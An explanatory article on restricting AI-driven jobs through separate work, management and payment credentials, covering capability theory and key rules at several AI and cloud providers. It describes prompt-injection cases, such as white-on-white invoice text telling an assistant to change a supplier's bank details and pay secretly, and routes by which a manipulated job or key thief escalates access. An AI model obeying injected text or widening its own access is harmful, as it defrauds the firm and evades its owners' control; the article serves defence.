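# Limiting what an AI-driven job can do through its credentials: separate keys for work, management and payments

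## How a language model acts through a credential

Companies increasingly give office and programming work to automated jobs in which a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses what to do next. A model by itself only produces output such as text. To read a bank statement or issue a refund, the software around the model must send requests to outside services. A protected service accepts a request only if it carries a credential, which is a secret or signed token that the service accepts as proof of authorisation. The credential's permissions therefore limit what the job can do with it, whatever the model writes.

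One way to use that limit is to split the credentials. A *work key* permits only the operations the job needs for its ordinary task. A person keeps any credential that can start a payment, as well as the *management key*, which can create further keys, invite users or change security settings. If the model then proposes a transfer, by mistake or because somebody tricked it, the service refuses it.

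The running example is a small firm that keeps its accounts with an online accounting service. The service imports the firm's bank transactions, collects supplier invoices, holds the ledger and can also pay bills from the bank account. Every night, a job driven by a language model reads the new transactions and supplier invoices, records them in the ledger and drafts invoices to customers. In the morning, the owner reviews the drafts, sends them and pays the suppliers.

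### From proposed call to executed request

For each supplier invoice, the job's software sends the model a prompt containing the owner's instructions, the text of the invoice and a list of tools. Each tool is a named operation with a description and expected arguments. One sample tool in *Function calling*, an OpenAI guide for developers, issues refunds for lost orders. OpenAI's systems insert the tool definitions into the system message, the part of the prompt that holds the developer's instructions, so the model receives them as text, like the rest of the prompt.

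The model outputs a structured proposal, such as the tool name `create_ledger_entry` with a supplier, a date, an amount of €480 and the category "office supplies". The proposal alone does not change the ledger. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". Usually, the firm's own code extracts the arguments, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which proposes another call or finishes. One night's work may take dozens of these rounds.

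To run the operation, the code builds an ordinary web request and attaches the credential, usually in a header line. The model doesn't need to see the secret. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the model only names a connection, and a trusted component outside the job adds the credential to the outgoing request. Such a component is called a *credential broker*. But in many jobs, a user pastes the key into the prompt or a developer writes it into a tool's configuration, and copies end up in conversation histories, logs and error messages.

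The service checks that the request's credential is valid and covers the operation. If so, it executes the request. If the credential is valid but doesn't cover the operation, the service usually returns status code 403, "Forbidden", and the ledger doesn't change. The model receives the refusal as the result of its call.

Many jobs reach a service through an *MCP server*, an intermediary that offers tools to a model under a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes these tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and call them without a person choosing each one. A server can be a process on the same machine or a remote service (Model Context Protocol architecture pages, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. If a remote server supports it, the client must send a token with every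 request, and the server must check that the token is meant for that server. In the specification's example, a client without the scope `files:write` tries to write a file and gets a 403 reply that includes the missing scope. Local servers take their credentials from the settings of the machine they run on.

The same rules forbid an MCP server from passing on tokens meant for another recipient, so a server that provides access to the accounting service needs a separate credential for that service. This second credential matters more for the firm's money, because if it is a full-access key, the server has full access to the accounting service, however limited its tool looks.

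### API keys, OAuth tokens and scopes

An *API key* is a string that a service issues to an account holder, whose software sends it with each request. Some keys grant all of the account's rights, and others grant only a chosen subset. Many have no expiry date. *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), puts shared keys and static tokens at the lowest of five maturity levels, because a single leak exposes every job that holds the key until someone replaces it everywhere.

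OAuth access tokens address a related problem. Applications used to ask users for their passwords to other services. A password gave an application all of the user's access to a service, and cutting off one application meant changing the password for all of them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that most large services now follow, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the access, and that server issues the printing service its own token. The token grants access for specific scopes and a specific duration, and the servers enforce both.

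A *scope* is a named permission attached to a credential, which the service checks on each request. The accounting service might have `ledger:write` and `payments:create`. The service decides what each scope allows. If it has a single "accounting" scope that covers both ledger entries and payments, customers cannot use scopes to grant one without the other.

A job refused with a 403 error may still get access later. The Model Context Protocol advises software that acts for a user to respond to a missing scope by requesting a new token with more scopes. Software that acts on its own behalf may do the same or give up. AWS lists as a common mistake that operators widen an agent's permissions after access-denied errors without asking whether the access fits the agent's purpose. A refusal therefore holds only if someone outside the job decides whether to issue a wider token and checks the request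 before approving it.

### Work, management and payment

Separating the keys requires sorting a service's operations by their effect. *Management operations* change who can do what. *Payment operations* move money or commit the account holder to pay. The rest are the service's ordinary operations, and the work key permits the ones the job needs.

| Kind of operation | In the bookkeeping example | On the work key? |
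|---|---|---|
| Work | Read bank movements; read supplier invoices; read customer and supplier records; create ledger entries and attach invoices to them; create draft customer invoices | Yes |
| Management | Create keys; widen a key's scopes; invite users or change their roles; alter login and security settings; give another application access | No |
| Payment | Pay a supplier; approve a batch of payments; issue a refund; set up a standing order; buy a dearer subscription | No |

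Withholding payment permission from a job's key does little good if the key can create another key that has it. A job's *reach* is every operation it can cause with the credentials it holds or can obtain by using them. The work key's scopes describe that reach only if none of them lets the job obtain another credential.

Some operations are hard to assign to one of the three keys. Changing the bank details in a supplier's record moves no money and gives nobody new rights, but it determines where the next payment goes. Sending an invoice to a customer is ordinary work, but a wrong invoice is hard to take back. The bookkeeping job's work key allows neither operation because the nightly task doesn't require them. If a service's scope for supplier records also covered their bank details, the firm would have to either give the job a wider key or have it do less.

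### Error, manipulation and theft

A model can make mistakes. It may read €1,250.00 as €125,000, or take an ambiguous instruction to mean more than the owner intended. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they cause reboots. Such mistakes can do severe damage without any attacker, as when an agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS.

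Manipulation requires an attacker, but the attacker doesn't need access to the firm's systems. In *prompt injection*, the attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, where one candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it for interview. *Счет с подменой реквизитов, который видит только ИИ*, a practitioner's post on the Russian accounting site Klerk.ru, describes a similar attack on bookkeeping. A supplier's email arrives with an invoice and a line in white type on a white background. The line tells the assistant that the supplier's bank details have changed, and instructs it to update the record and prepare the payment without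 telling the bookkeeper.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, describes this attacker as someone who controls content but not code. The tools work as programmed, and the model turns the attacker's sentence into a well-formed call, though some models do this far more readily than others. The model is then what security researchers call a *confused deputy*, a program induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

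In the remaining kind of failure, the attacker takes over the job's software or copies its key. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs record all of this as normal activity by a trusted agent. An attacker who copies the key can act without the job. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which any party that holds them can use just as any other holder can. That definition comes from Jones and Hardt (2012), *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion standard under the same main title. Kenney and colleagues describe how a secret leaks. It enters a prompt or a configuration file, and copies spread through logs and stored conversations. An injected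 instruction or an ordinary error then exposes one of the copies, and if the token is long-lived, it keeps working outside the job and outside the firm.

These failures overlap in practice. The procurement agent is a case of compromised software, but the agencies also call it a confused deputy because the attacker works through requests to the agent. The difference hardly affects the accounting service, which in every case receives a request with a credential attached. Mellafe Zuvic similarly argues that injected text and a backdoor hidden in the model both end in a proposed call, which can be checked without knowing which of them produced it. Limiting the credential is attractive largely because the firm does not have to work out in advance how the job will fail.

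### A rule in the prompt and a refusal by the service

The firm could more simply give the job a full-access key and write "never send money" in the prompt. Developers often write such rules, and OpenAI advises them to explain in the system prompt when to use each tool and when not to. This is sensible advice for guiding a model's ordinary choices. A prompt can also set rules that no scope can express, such as not drafting an invoice for a customer who is in dispute with the firm.

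But the model receives the rule as text, alongside the text of the invoice. David C contrasts this with databases, which attackers long targeted with a similar trick through web forms. Programmers can stop that trick by fixing the command in advance and passing the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training a model to favour its developer's instructions, or marking outside content as data, makes an attack less likely to succeed. David C thinks it is quite possible that neither will ever stop such attacks completely, and advises designers to rely more on safeguards that don't use a language model.

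The scope check at the accounting service is a safeguard of that kind. The service compares the requested operation with the key's permissions. It doesn't use the text of the invoice, so no wording there can change the result. The check can still fail if the service has a bug or the scope is badly defined, but an engineer can find and fix those faults.

Leaving the payment tool off the list that the model receives gives moderate protection. As long as the software is intact, calling a tool that does not exist has no effect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. However, the list does nothing against a thief who has the key, and it does little if one of the remaining tools is general, such as a command line from which the model can compose any request. A limit on the key itself still holds in both situations.

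People often add a human check. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. AWS distinguishes agents that act at a user's request from agents that a schedule or an event sets off. The bookkeeping job is the second kind, and nobody is there to deny a call when it runs at three in the morning. The owner reviews the drafts later, and that review covers only what the job left for it.

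This refusal is coarse, because a scope controls whether the job may create ledger entries at all but can't verify that a particular entry is true. Checking that the amount is a number and the account is a string doesn't help either, because the attacker's account number is as well-formed as the supplier's. Catching a false entry requires *per-call authorization*, which checks the actual values of each proposed action, such as amount and recipient, before it runs. Without it, a manipulated bookkeeping job can still file an invoice with the wrong bank details, and an owner who trusts the ledger may pay it by hand. The service can also refuse harmless requests made with the work key. If the owner wants the job to pay an overdue electricity bill overnight, the bill has to wait until someone with a key that allows payments is awake.

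## What access-control theory says a restricted key can guarantee

Most of the reasoning behind restricted keys dates from the 1960s to the 1980s, when many people shared one large computer and its operators had to keep each person's programs out of the others' files. Theorists call a restricted key a *capability*. According to the chapter *Early Capability Architectures*, the word comes from a 1966 design by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT. In that design, every running computation had a list of capabilities, each specifying an object, such as a stretch of memory, and the actions the computation could take on it. A computation could start another and give it some of these capabilities, optionally with reduced rights, but it could not pass on a right it lacked. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket"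 that proves its presenter's right to an object. API keys and access tokens work in much the same way.

### The argument and its premises

For the bookkeeping job, the guarantee rests on three premises:

1. The accounting service checks every request against the permissions of the key that comes with it.
2. The job starts with the work key and no other.
3. No operation that the work key permits gives the job a key that permits more.

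The job's first request must then carry the work key, so the service executes it only if the key permits that operation. The result cannot include a stronger key, so every later request must also carry the work key. The job therefore cannot get the service to do anything the key does not permit. This argument does not depend on how the model behaves, so it holds whether the model is careless or manipulated.

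Saltzer and Schroeder call the first premise *complete mediation*, which means that a system must check every access to every object. They are wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. If the accounting service treats a key as valid for ten minutes after checking it, a thief can keep using the key for up to ten minutes after the owner revokes it. The premise also fails if a forgotten route into the service, such as an old version of its interface, skips the check.

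The third premise has a counterpart in the hardware that Saltzer and Schroeder describe. A processor register holds the limits of the memory a program may use, and the processor checks every memory reference against them. If the program could load new limits into the register, the check would protect nothing, so the processor accepts the load instruction only while a certain bit is on. An ordinary program can turn that bit on only through an instruction that, in the same step, hands control to the supervisor, the trusted core of the operating system. Separating the work key from the management key similarly lets the job use its permissions while only somebody else can change them.

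The work key should follow the principle of *least privilege*, which says that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an error. It also shortens investigations, since fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. For example, if the bookkeeping job cannot make payments, the owner can rule it out when an unexplained payment leaves the firm's account.

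Saltzer and Schroeder also advise designers to list what a program may do and refuse everything else. If the owner forgets a permission, the job fails visibly and the owner adds it. Omissions are harder to notice when a key allows "everything except payments". If the service introduces a new kind of payout and nobody adds it to the exceptions, the key permits it, and the owner may not notice until somebody uses it.

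The reasoning above applies to a model of the system. In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop calls a model *safe* if no sequence of steps leads to an unwanted transfer of rights or information, and a real system *secure* only if its model is safe and its code implements the model correctly. A work key can therefore be safe in the model even though a bug in the service's code could leave the real system insecure. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole.

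### Calculating a job's reach

The second and third premises are easy to get wrong, because a job can obtain a permission indirectly. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a user, O'Hara, and a file. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read the file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change the list of people who have access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on.

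For a job with keys, the same question has a mechanical answer:

1. List every key that the job holds at the start. Access to a file or a mailbox counts as a key here.
2. List every operation that those keys permit.
3. Add any key that one of those operations creates or reveals. If an operation widens an existing key, count the wider version as a new key.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until a round adds nothing.

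In symbols, let *K*₀ be the set of keys at the start, *P*(*K*) the operations that a set of keys *K* permits, and *N*(*K*) the keys that those operations create or reveal. Each round computes

*K*ᵢ₊₁ = *K*ᵢ ∪ *N*(*K*ᵢ).

When a round leaves the set unchanged, the set is a *fixed point*, *K*\*, and the job's reach is *P*(*K*\*). If there are a finite number *n* of possible operations and the calculation ignores keys that permit no additional ones, at most *n* rounds can add a key, so the calculation always ends.

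Suppose first that the job has only the work key. None of its reading, ledger and drafting operations creates a key, so the first round adds nothing and the job's reach is just the operations listed on the key. This assumes that the firm's data contains no keys the job can read. If a bookkeeper once pasted a payment key into the notes on a supplier, the job can obtain that key by reading supplier records, and the calculation has to continue.

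Suppose the owner adds one scope, `keys:create`, so the job can give a temporary key to a helper program. The outcome depends on the service's rule for *minting*, the creation of a new credential with an existing one, and services differ in which rule they apply. Under a loose rule, the new key can have any permission in the account. The first round then adds a management key and a payment key, so the reach becomes the whole account despite the restrictions on the work key. Under a strict rule, the new key can permit only what its parent permits, so minting adds no other operation to the reach. A smaller problem may remain under the strict rule, because a minted key may keep working after the owner revokes the original.

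In the third case, the work key is as narrow as in the first, but the job's software can also read files on the firm's computer. One file contains a payment key left over from an old script. The first round of the calculation adds that key, and the second adds paying suppliers, approving batches and issuing refunds. None of these actions yields another key, so the calculation stops with the job able to empty the bank account but unable to invite users.

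The accounting service works correctly in this third case. It would refuse a payment request that carried the work key, and it accepts one that carries the payment key. Its settings page correctly shows that the work key has no payment permission. The owner can find the problem only by starting the calculation from everything the job can use, including files and other services. Access to the owner's mailbox could be worse, because a password-reset email may give the job full control of the account.

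### Why no general test exists

The bookkeeping cases are small enough to work out by hand. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether one procedure could answer such questions for every possible system. They model a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that object. The system's rules are commands of the form "if these rights are in these cells, make these changes". A change can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a user, program or object. The table is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it.

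Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system. Their proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The proof represents each square of the tape as a program in the table, and the symbol on that square as a right the program has over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each step of the machine is a command that deletes some rights and adds others, and the command for moving onto fresh tape also creates a new program. The right that represents the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A general test for safety would therefore also solve the problem about Turing machines, which is impossible.

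One can still prove that a particular system is safe, as Harrison and colleagues point out. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main result stands. One error was in a proof about systems whose commands make only one change each, and the other was in a link between two versions of the safety question.

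The proof relies on creating new programs to extend the tape. Banning all creation makes the problem decidable, but Harrison and colleagues also proved that this restricted problem is complete for polynomial space, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Such problems probably take exponential time. Commands can still add and delete rights in very long sequences, and an exact answer may depend on the order.

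The work key avoids this difficulty because it permits no management operations. The job can't change the table of rights, so its permissions at the service remain those the table lists now.

If the owner does want to allow a few management operations, the reach calculation still gives a cautious answer. It ignores deletions, so permissions only accumulate. Commands in the 1976 model check whether rights are present, not whether they are absent, so an extra right cannot block a command. For a service that works this way, the calculation may include operations that the job could never reach, but it won't omit any that the job can reach. However, it needs a finite list of operations. Bishop reports a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo that safety remains undecidable in general even if nobody can delete anything. In the general model, every new object can bring new rights, so the list has no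 end.

The calculation also leaves out the owner, who could give the job a payment key at any time. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing reliable people from the table before testing it, because otherwise almost every system counts as unsafe. Leaving out the owner is reasonable if the owner is reliable, but an owner who approves every request for wider access should be included.

Other models have fixed rules that make the question much easier. The *take-grant model*, which Bishop describes, represents a system as a diagram. Its points are users, programs and files, and each arrow is labelled with the rights that one point has over another. A program with the *take* right over a file can acquire any right that the file holds. A program with the *grant* right over another program can pass on its own rights to it. Programs can also give up rights and create any number of new points. Even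 so, the time a computer needs to check whether a given program can ever get a given right is proportional to the size of the diagram.

The leftover payment key is a simple example, since the job has the *take* right over a file that holds the right to pay. In the model, if a chain of take or grant arrows connects cooperating programs, any of them can also obtain any right that another has, whichever way the arrows point. An attacker who manipulates two jobs can make them cooperate. So if the bookkeeping job can exchange keys with a second job that sends the firm's email, the owner should work out what the two can do together.

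### Attenuation and macaroons

Creating a new key need not be dangerous if it can never permit more than the key it came from. Deriving a weaker credential this way is called *attenuation*. Bishop describes another family of systems with this property, in which a new program never has more rights than its creator and chains of creation cannot loop back to an earlier type of program. Safety is decidable for those systems.

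Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced a credential with attenuation built into its mathematics. In their slides, Birgisson and colleagues start from the web cookie, which is easy to steal and carries broad authority. A standard way to protect a cookie from tampering is a message authentication code (MAC), a short code computed from a text and a secret key. Nobody can produce the right code without the key or work back from the code to the key. Macaroons use a chain of these codes, with each code serving as the key for the next:

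1. The accounting service has a secret root key, *k*₀. It chooses an identifier for the firm's account, computes *t*₀ = MAC(*k*₀, identifier), and gives the owner's software the identifier and *t*₀. Together they form a macaroon that permits everything in the account.
2. The owner's software adds a restriction, or *caveat*. Here *c*₁ is "only the bookkeeping operations", and the software computes *t*₁ = MAC(*t*₀, *c*₁).
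3. It adds a second caveat, *c*₂, "only before 04:00", and computes *t*₂ = MAC(*t*₁, *c*₂). The job receives the identifier, both caveats and *t*₂, but neither *t*₀ nor *t*₁.
4. When the job sends a request, the service uses *k*₀ to compute the whole chain again. If its result matches *t*₂, it checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

To remove the time limit, the job would need *t*₁, which it can't calculate from *t*₂. If it changes the wording of a caveat, the codes no longer match and the service rejects the request. It can add a third caveat by computing MAC(*t*₂, *c*₃), but the service will accept the new key in fewer situations than the old one. Adding a caveat doesn't require contacting the service, so the owner's software could make a separate key for every invoice. A caveat can also require proof from another service, for example that the owner has recently logged in.

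Macaroons can work with existing tokens. In slides, Madden (2024) treats OAuth scopes and expiry times as caveats, with the earliest expiry in the chain taking effect, so a derived key can't outlast its parent. Madden also cautions that macaroons have no official standard, and that the software library serving as an informal one is quirky and not widely liked. The accounting service would have to support macaroons before the firm could benefit.

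The mathematics protects the firm only from someone who never had the broader key. If the job holds *t*₀ and derives *t*₂ for itself, it can still use *t*₀. Classical capability systems allow this because they rely on each program to protect its own credentials and narrow them before passing them on. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that a language-model agent must not be trusted to do this. A manipulated model could skip the narrowing or give a helper program the broad key. Noyan therefore has trusted software outside the agent choose the permissions and issue the credentials.

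This works only if the attacker can't influence that software either. Noyan's design uses a second, smaller model to predict the necessary permissions from a description of the task, and Noyan acknowledges that the model will grant too much if an attacker has altered the description. The bookkeeping job does the same task every night, so the owner can avoid the problem by writing a fixed list of permissions. For an assistant with a new task every hour, a person or a program has to read each request and decide which permissions to grant.

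### Misuse of permitted operations

A restricted key doesn't stop a job from misusing the operations the key permits. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident that gave rise to the term. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for its debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

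The operating system did check the request, but the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission, and had no way to specify which one to use. Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file alone and have each user supply a capability for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

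An MCP server that uses one full-access key for several jobs is in a similar position to the compiler. Giving each job its own narrow key fixes that, but helps less with confusion inside the model. The compiler's programmer could decide once which capability belonged to which output, whereas the bookkeeping model chooses its actions anew after reading each invoice. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gives the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks in a programming-language setting. It relates this freedom to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input doesn't influence protected actions. The bookkeeping job can hardly have that property, since its purpose is to turn suppliers' text into ledger entries.

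A hidden instruction in an invoice can therefore produce a thousand duplicate entries, all within the key's scope. The firm can reduce the damage by running the job separately for each invoice, with a macaroon that names the supplier. Text from one supplier then couldn't alter another's records, but the model would still choose the amount.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe a stronger measure, the *protected subsystem*, which is a program with sole access to certain data. Other programs can reach that data only through the subsystem's fixed entry points, where its programmer can enforce almost any rule, such as requiring two users to agree before a file changes. Per-call authorization applies much the same idea to a model's tool calls, and Mellafe Zuvic considers it part of complete mediation. On that stricter reading, checking only the key and the type of operation is not complete mediation.

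### Leaks through permitted channels

A job can also do harm by passing on what it reads. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, examined how to stop a program from transmitting information to any program except its caller. The program might leave data in storage for others to read later, hide it in a legitimate output such as the bill for its services, or use a *covert channel*, something not intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

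For a small firm, the job's ordinary outputs are the most important route for leaks. An injected instruction could make the bookkeeping job copy the firm's bank balance, or another customer's prices, into the small print of a draft invoice. If the owner sends the invoice without reading it closely, the customer learns the figure. The work key permits both the reading and the writing, so the leak requires no new permission. Bishop handles such cases with separate rules for information flow, because the rules for transferring rights don't cover them. The owner could close this path by moving the drafting to a second job that can't read bank movements, but the firm would then have two jobs and two keys to maintain.

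Leaks also affect the reach calculation. Suppose the job can read the file with the old payment key, but the firm's network blocks it from sending payment requests. The job's own reach then includes no payments. But it can still write the key into a draft invoice, and whoever receives the invoice can use the key from elsewhere. The firm therefore has to keep stronger keys out of everything the job can read, even if the job cannot use them itself.

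## How services separate work keys from management keys

Each service sets its own rules on whether one key can produce a stronger one, and publishes them in its documentation for developers. Four questions help in comparing the rules:

1. Can a job use its work key to mint another key?
2. Does the service accept a management key for ordinary work?
3. Can the holder of a management key mint another management key?
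4. Must a person be present when somebody creates a credential?

If a thief can use a stolen management key to create another, revoking the stolen one doesn't end the thief's access. Requiring a person to be present helps because a manipulated job can send requests at any hour but usually can't log in to a website as the owner.

Documentation is good evidence of the rule a provider intends, but it can't show that the provider's code enforces the rule everywhere. It also contains little information about how customers set up their accounts.

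The bookkeeping job needs a key from a model provider as well as one from the accounting service. The examples here are OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their own models; OpenRouter, which resells many companies' models through one interface; and the cloud platform AWS. At a model provider, ordinary work means sending prompts and receiving output.

### Separate kinds of key at OpenAI and OpenRouter

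OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers to use standard API keys for application requests and Admin API keys for administration, such as managing users, projects and keys. OpenAI refuses Admin keys at endpoints (the addresses software sends requests to) that aren't for administration. Developers therefore have one less reason to put an Admin key in a job's settings, because the job couldn't use it to call a model.

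However, OpenAI's *Admin API Keys* includes an operation that creates another Admin key, so a thief could make a spare before the owner deletes the stolen key. The same interface lists every Admin key with its creation date and last use, which would help the owner find the spare. Deleting a key revokes it within seconds. Most other changes to a key's access take up to 15 minutes, and some take longer, so a key may keep its old permissions for a while after the owner narrows them.

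OpenAI has separate Admin keys for the ChatGPT workspaces of companies and universities. OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* explains that a workspace owner can choose a key's permissions by category, such as users, usage limits or service accounts. A reporting job could therefore get a key that can read analytics and cannot manage users. But an owner's new key can default to all available permissions and no expiry date, so the owner has to check both settings to get a narrow key.

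OpenRouter also separates the two kinds of key. Its management routes reject regular keys, and its model endpoints reject management keys. It differs from OpenAI in how management keys are created. The fields in OpenRouter's *Create a new API key* include a name, an expiry date, a spending limit and a workspace, but none produces a management key. A person creates management keys on the website. Their permissions are fixed at creation, so nobody can expand them later.

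A thief with a read/write OpenRouter management key can still get model output by creating a regular key, whose secret OpenRouter returns in the response, and sending prompts with it. The thief can also raise the spending limit on an existing key. The separation does prevent a job with a regular key from using management functions.

OpenRouter offers read-only management keys for monitoring. However, two requests that look up which safety rules apply to a member or a key need a read/write key, because they create the assignment if it doesn't exist yet. An owner who sorted operations by name would mistake both for read-only.

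The computer-vision company Roboflow lets some keys create others. According to its *Manage API Keys*, a scoped key needs a specific permission to create keys and can grant only abilities it already has, which is the strict rule from the reach calculation. On workspaces with Roboflow's advanced keys, a key made in the dashboard has every permission by default except the four for reading, creating, changing and revoking keys. This default stops the key from creating others but falls well short of least privilege.

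### Keys that carry a person's authority

Anthropic doesn't let software create API keys. A person has to create them on Anthropic's website, the Console, and only a member with the admin role can create Admin keys there. Anthropic's *Admin API* guide describes an interface that software can use to read, rename, disable and re-enable existing keys, and to manage an organisation's members, invitations and workspaces.

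A thief with an Admin key can still get new API keys indirectly. The Admin API can invite a new member as a developer, and developers can manage API keys. The thief could invite their own email address, accept the invitation, log in to the Console and create keys there. Requiring a person to create keys in the Console doesn't prevent this, because the thief can be that person. The reach calculation therefore has to count invitations as a way to create keys.

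The owner can't close this route by issuing a narrower Admin key for the Console. Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key* says these keys have no selectable scopes, so each one works at every endpoint that accepts Admin keys. Customers of Claude Enterprise, a separate product for large organisations, choose scopes for their keys, so they can issue one that reads the member list but can't change it.

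A key used for everyday work can also work as a management key. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes two kinds of key that act as an account. A personal key acts as the user who owns it, with that user's roles and permissions. A service account key acts as a non-human identity that the organisation sets up for a job. Whoever creates either kind can tie it to one workspace, which is a subdivision of the organisation, or leave it untied. Of these keys, the Admin API accepts only untied ones, which have all the permissions of the linked account.

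Suppose the firm's owner, who is also its Anthropic administrator, creates an untied personal key to try out the bookkeeping job and then leaves it in place. Each night the job uses the key only to send prompts, so its normal behaviour wouldn't reveal that the key also lets it change members' roles and invite new members. An untied key can also become a management key later, without anyone editing it, if the developer who created it becomes an administrator.

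Anthropic links keys to accounts so that a personal key stops working when its owner leaves the organisation, and a service account key stops working when an administrator archives the account. Anthropic's older workspace keys aren't linked to an account, so they keep working after the person who created them has left. But they work in only one workspace and carry no one's administrative rights. A firm can get both advantages by creating a service account without the admin role and restricting its key to the workspace where the job runs.

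AWS warns in its guidance on agents that some developers make a similar mistake by letting an agent assume a user's role when it acts for that user. This gives the agent all of the user's permissions for the whole session. AWS recommends passing along a signed statement of who the user is, so that the agent keeps its own, narrower permissions. Other services give customers less choice. The hosting company Railway, for example, issues unscoped tokens.

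### Short-lived tokens and the rules that issue them

*Workload identity federation* replaces a job's stored key, which a thief could copy, with proof of where the job runs. If the bookkeeping job ran on a rented cloud server, it could get access to a model in four steps:

1. The cloud provider gives the job a signed token that identifies it.
2. The job sends this token to the model provider.
3. The model provider verifies the signature and compares the token's contents with a rule that an administrator wrote earlier.
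4. If they match, the model provider returns an access token that lasts for a short time and acts as the service account named in the rule.

A thief who copies the access token has little time to use it. But a manipulated job is no more limited than before, because it can repeat the exchange whenever it needs a new token. Anthropic also warns that a long-lived secret earlier in the chain can undo the benefit, for example a static cloud password that lets its holder obtain identity tokens.

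With federation, whoever writes the rules has the power to create credentials. OpenAI limits this to people with permission to manage identity providers and their rules. A rule for its API can't include administrative scopes or grant more than the service account already has, so a job that relies on federation for that API can't obtain a management token, even if the administrator writes the rule carelessly.

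Anthropic allows federated management tokens with the scope `org:admin`, which covers the whole organisation. A person must create the rule for such a token in the Console, a step that Anthropic's *Manage WIF with the Admin API* (November 2026 version) calls "a deliberate human action, not something automation can bootstrap for itself". A job can then use the token to create service accounts, register identity providers and write further rules without anyone present.

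According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Manage WIF with the Admin API*, software with an `org:admin` token may write further rules only if they issue workspace-level tokens. It also may not change an identity provider that a rule that issues broader tokens depends on. Otherwise, an attacker with an `org:admin` token could replace the provider's signing keys, forge an identity and use the existing rule to get a management token. The token's holder therefore can't issue `org:admin` scope to another workload, but can create as many work credentials as they like. Anthropic's ban on software creating API keys doesn't prevent this, because the new credentials are tokens. The endpoints for these operations reject Admin keys.

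A rule's wording matters as much as who writes it. Anthropic gives an example with GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for software projects. A rule can name the project's protected main branch exactly, or end in an asterisk and match every job in the project, including those that run when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code. If an `org:admin` rule ends in an asterisk, anyone able to propose a change could obtain a token that manages the whole organisation.

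OpenAI's arrangement for Codex, its coding agent, is looser. *Manage Codex workload identity with the Admin API* describes a test version in which software with an Admin key can register an identity provider and write a rule for issuing tokens. If the key's owner is an administrator with the right to manage such rules, the rule can issue tokens for any existing user or service account in the company's ChatGPT workspace. Someone who stole the key could register a provider they control and choose an employee's account. The resulting tokens permit only Codex operations and last at most an hour, but the rule keeps issuing new ones. Disabling the rule revokes the tokens it has issued, so an owner who finds that an Admin key has leaked should look for unfamiliar rules as well as unfamiliar keys.

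### How one permission can defeat a narrow AWS policy

AWS has no separate type of management key. Each credential belongs to a user or a *role* (an identity that people and programs can take on temporarily), and policies determine which operations that user or role may perform. Customers can make these policies extremely precise, but they have to notice for themselves when a harmless-looking permission lets its holder gain a stronger one.

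Anyone who holds a user's access key can act as that user, so someone who can create keys for an administrator can act as that administrator. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives an example in which an administrator, María, delegates the creation of users to a colleague, Zhang. Zhang may also create access keys and reset passwords for other users, to help people who can't sign in. The policy therefore has to exclude María's account, which it does by name. This leaves a weakness of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. If the company appoints a second administrator and María forgets to add them to the exclusion, Zhang can create a key for that person's account.

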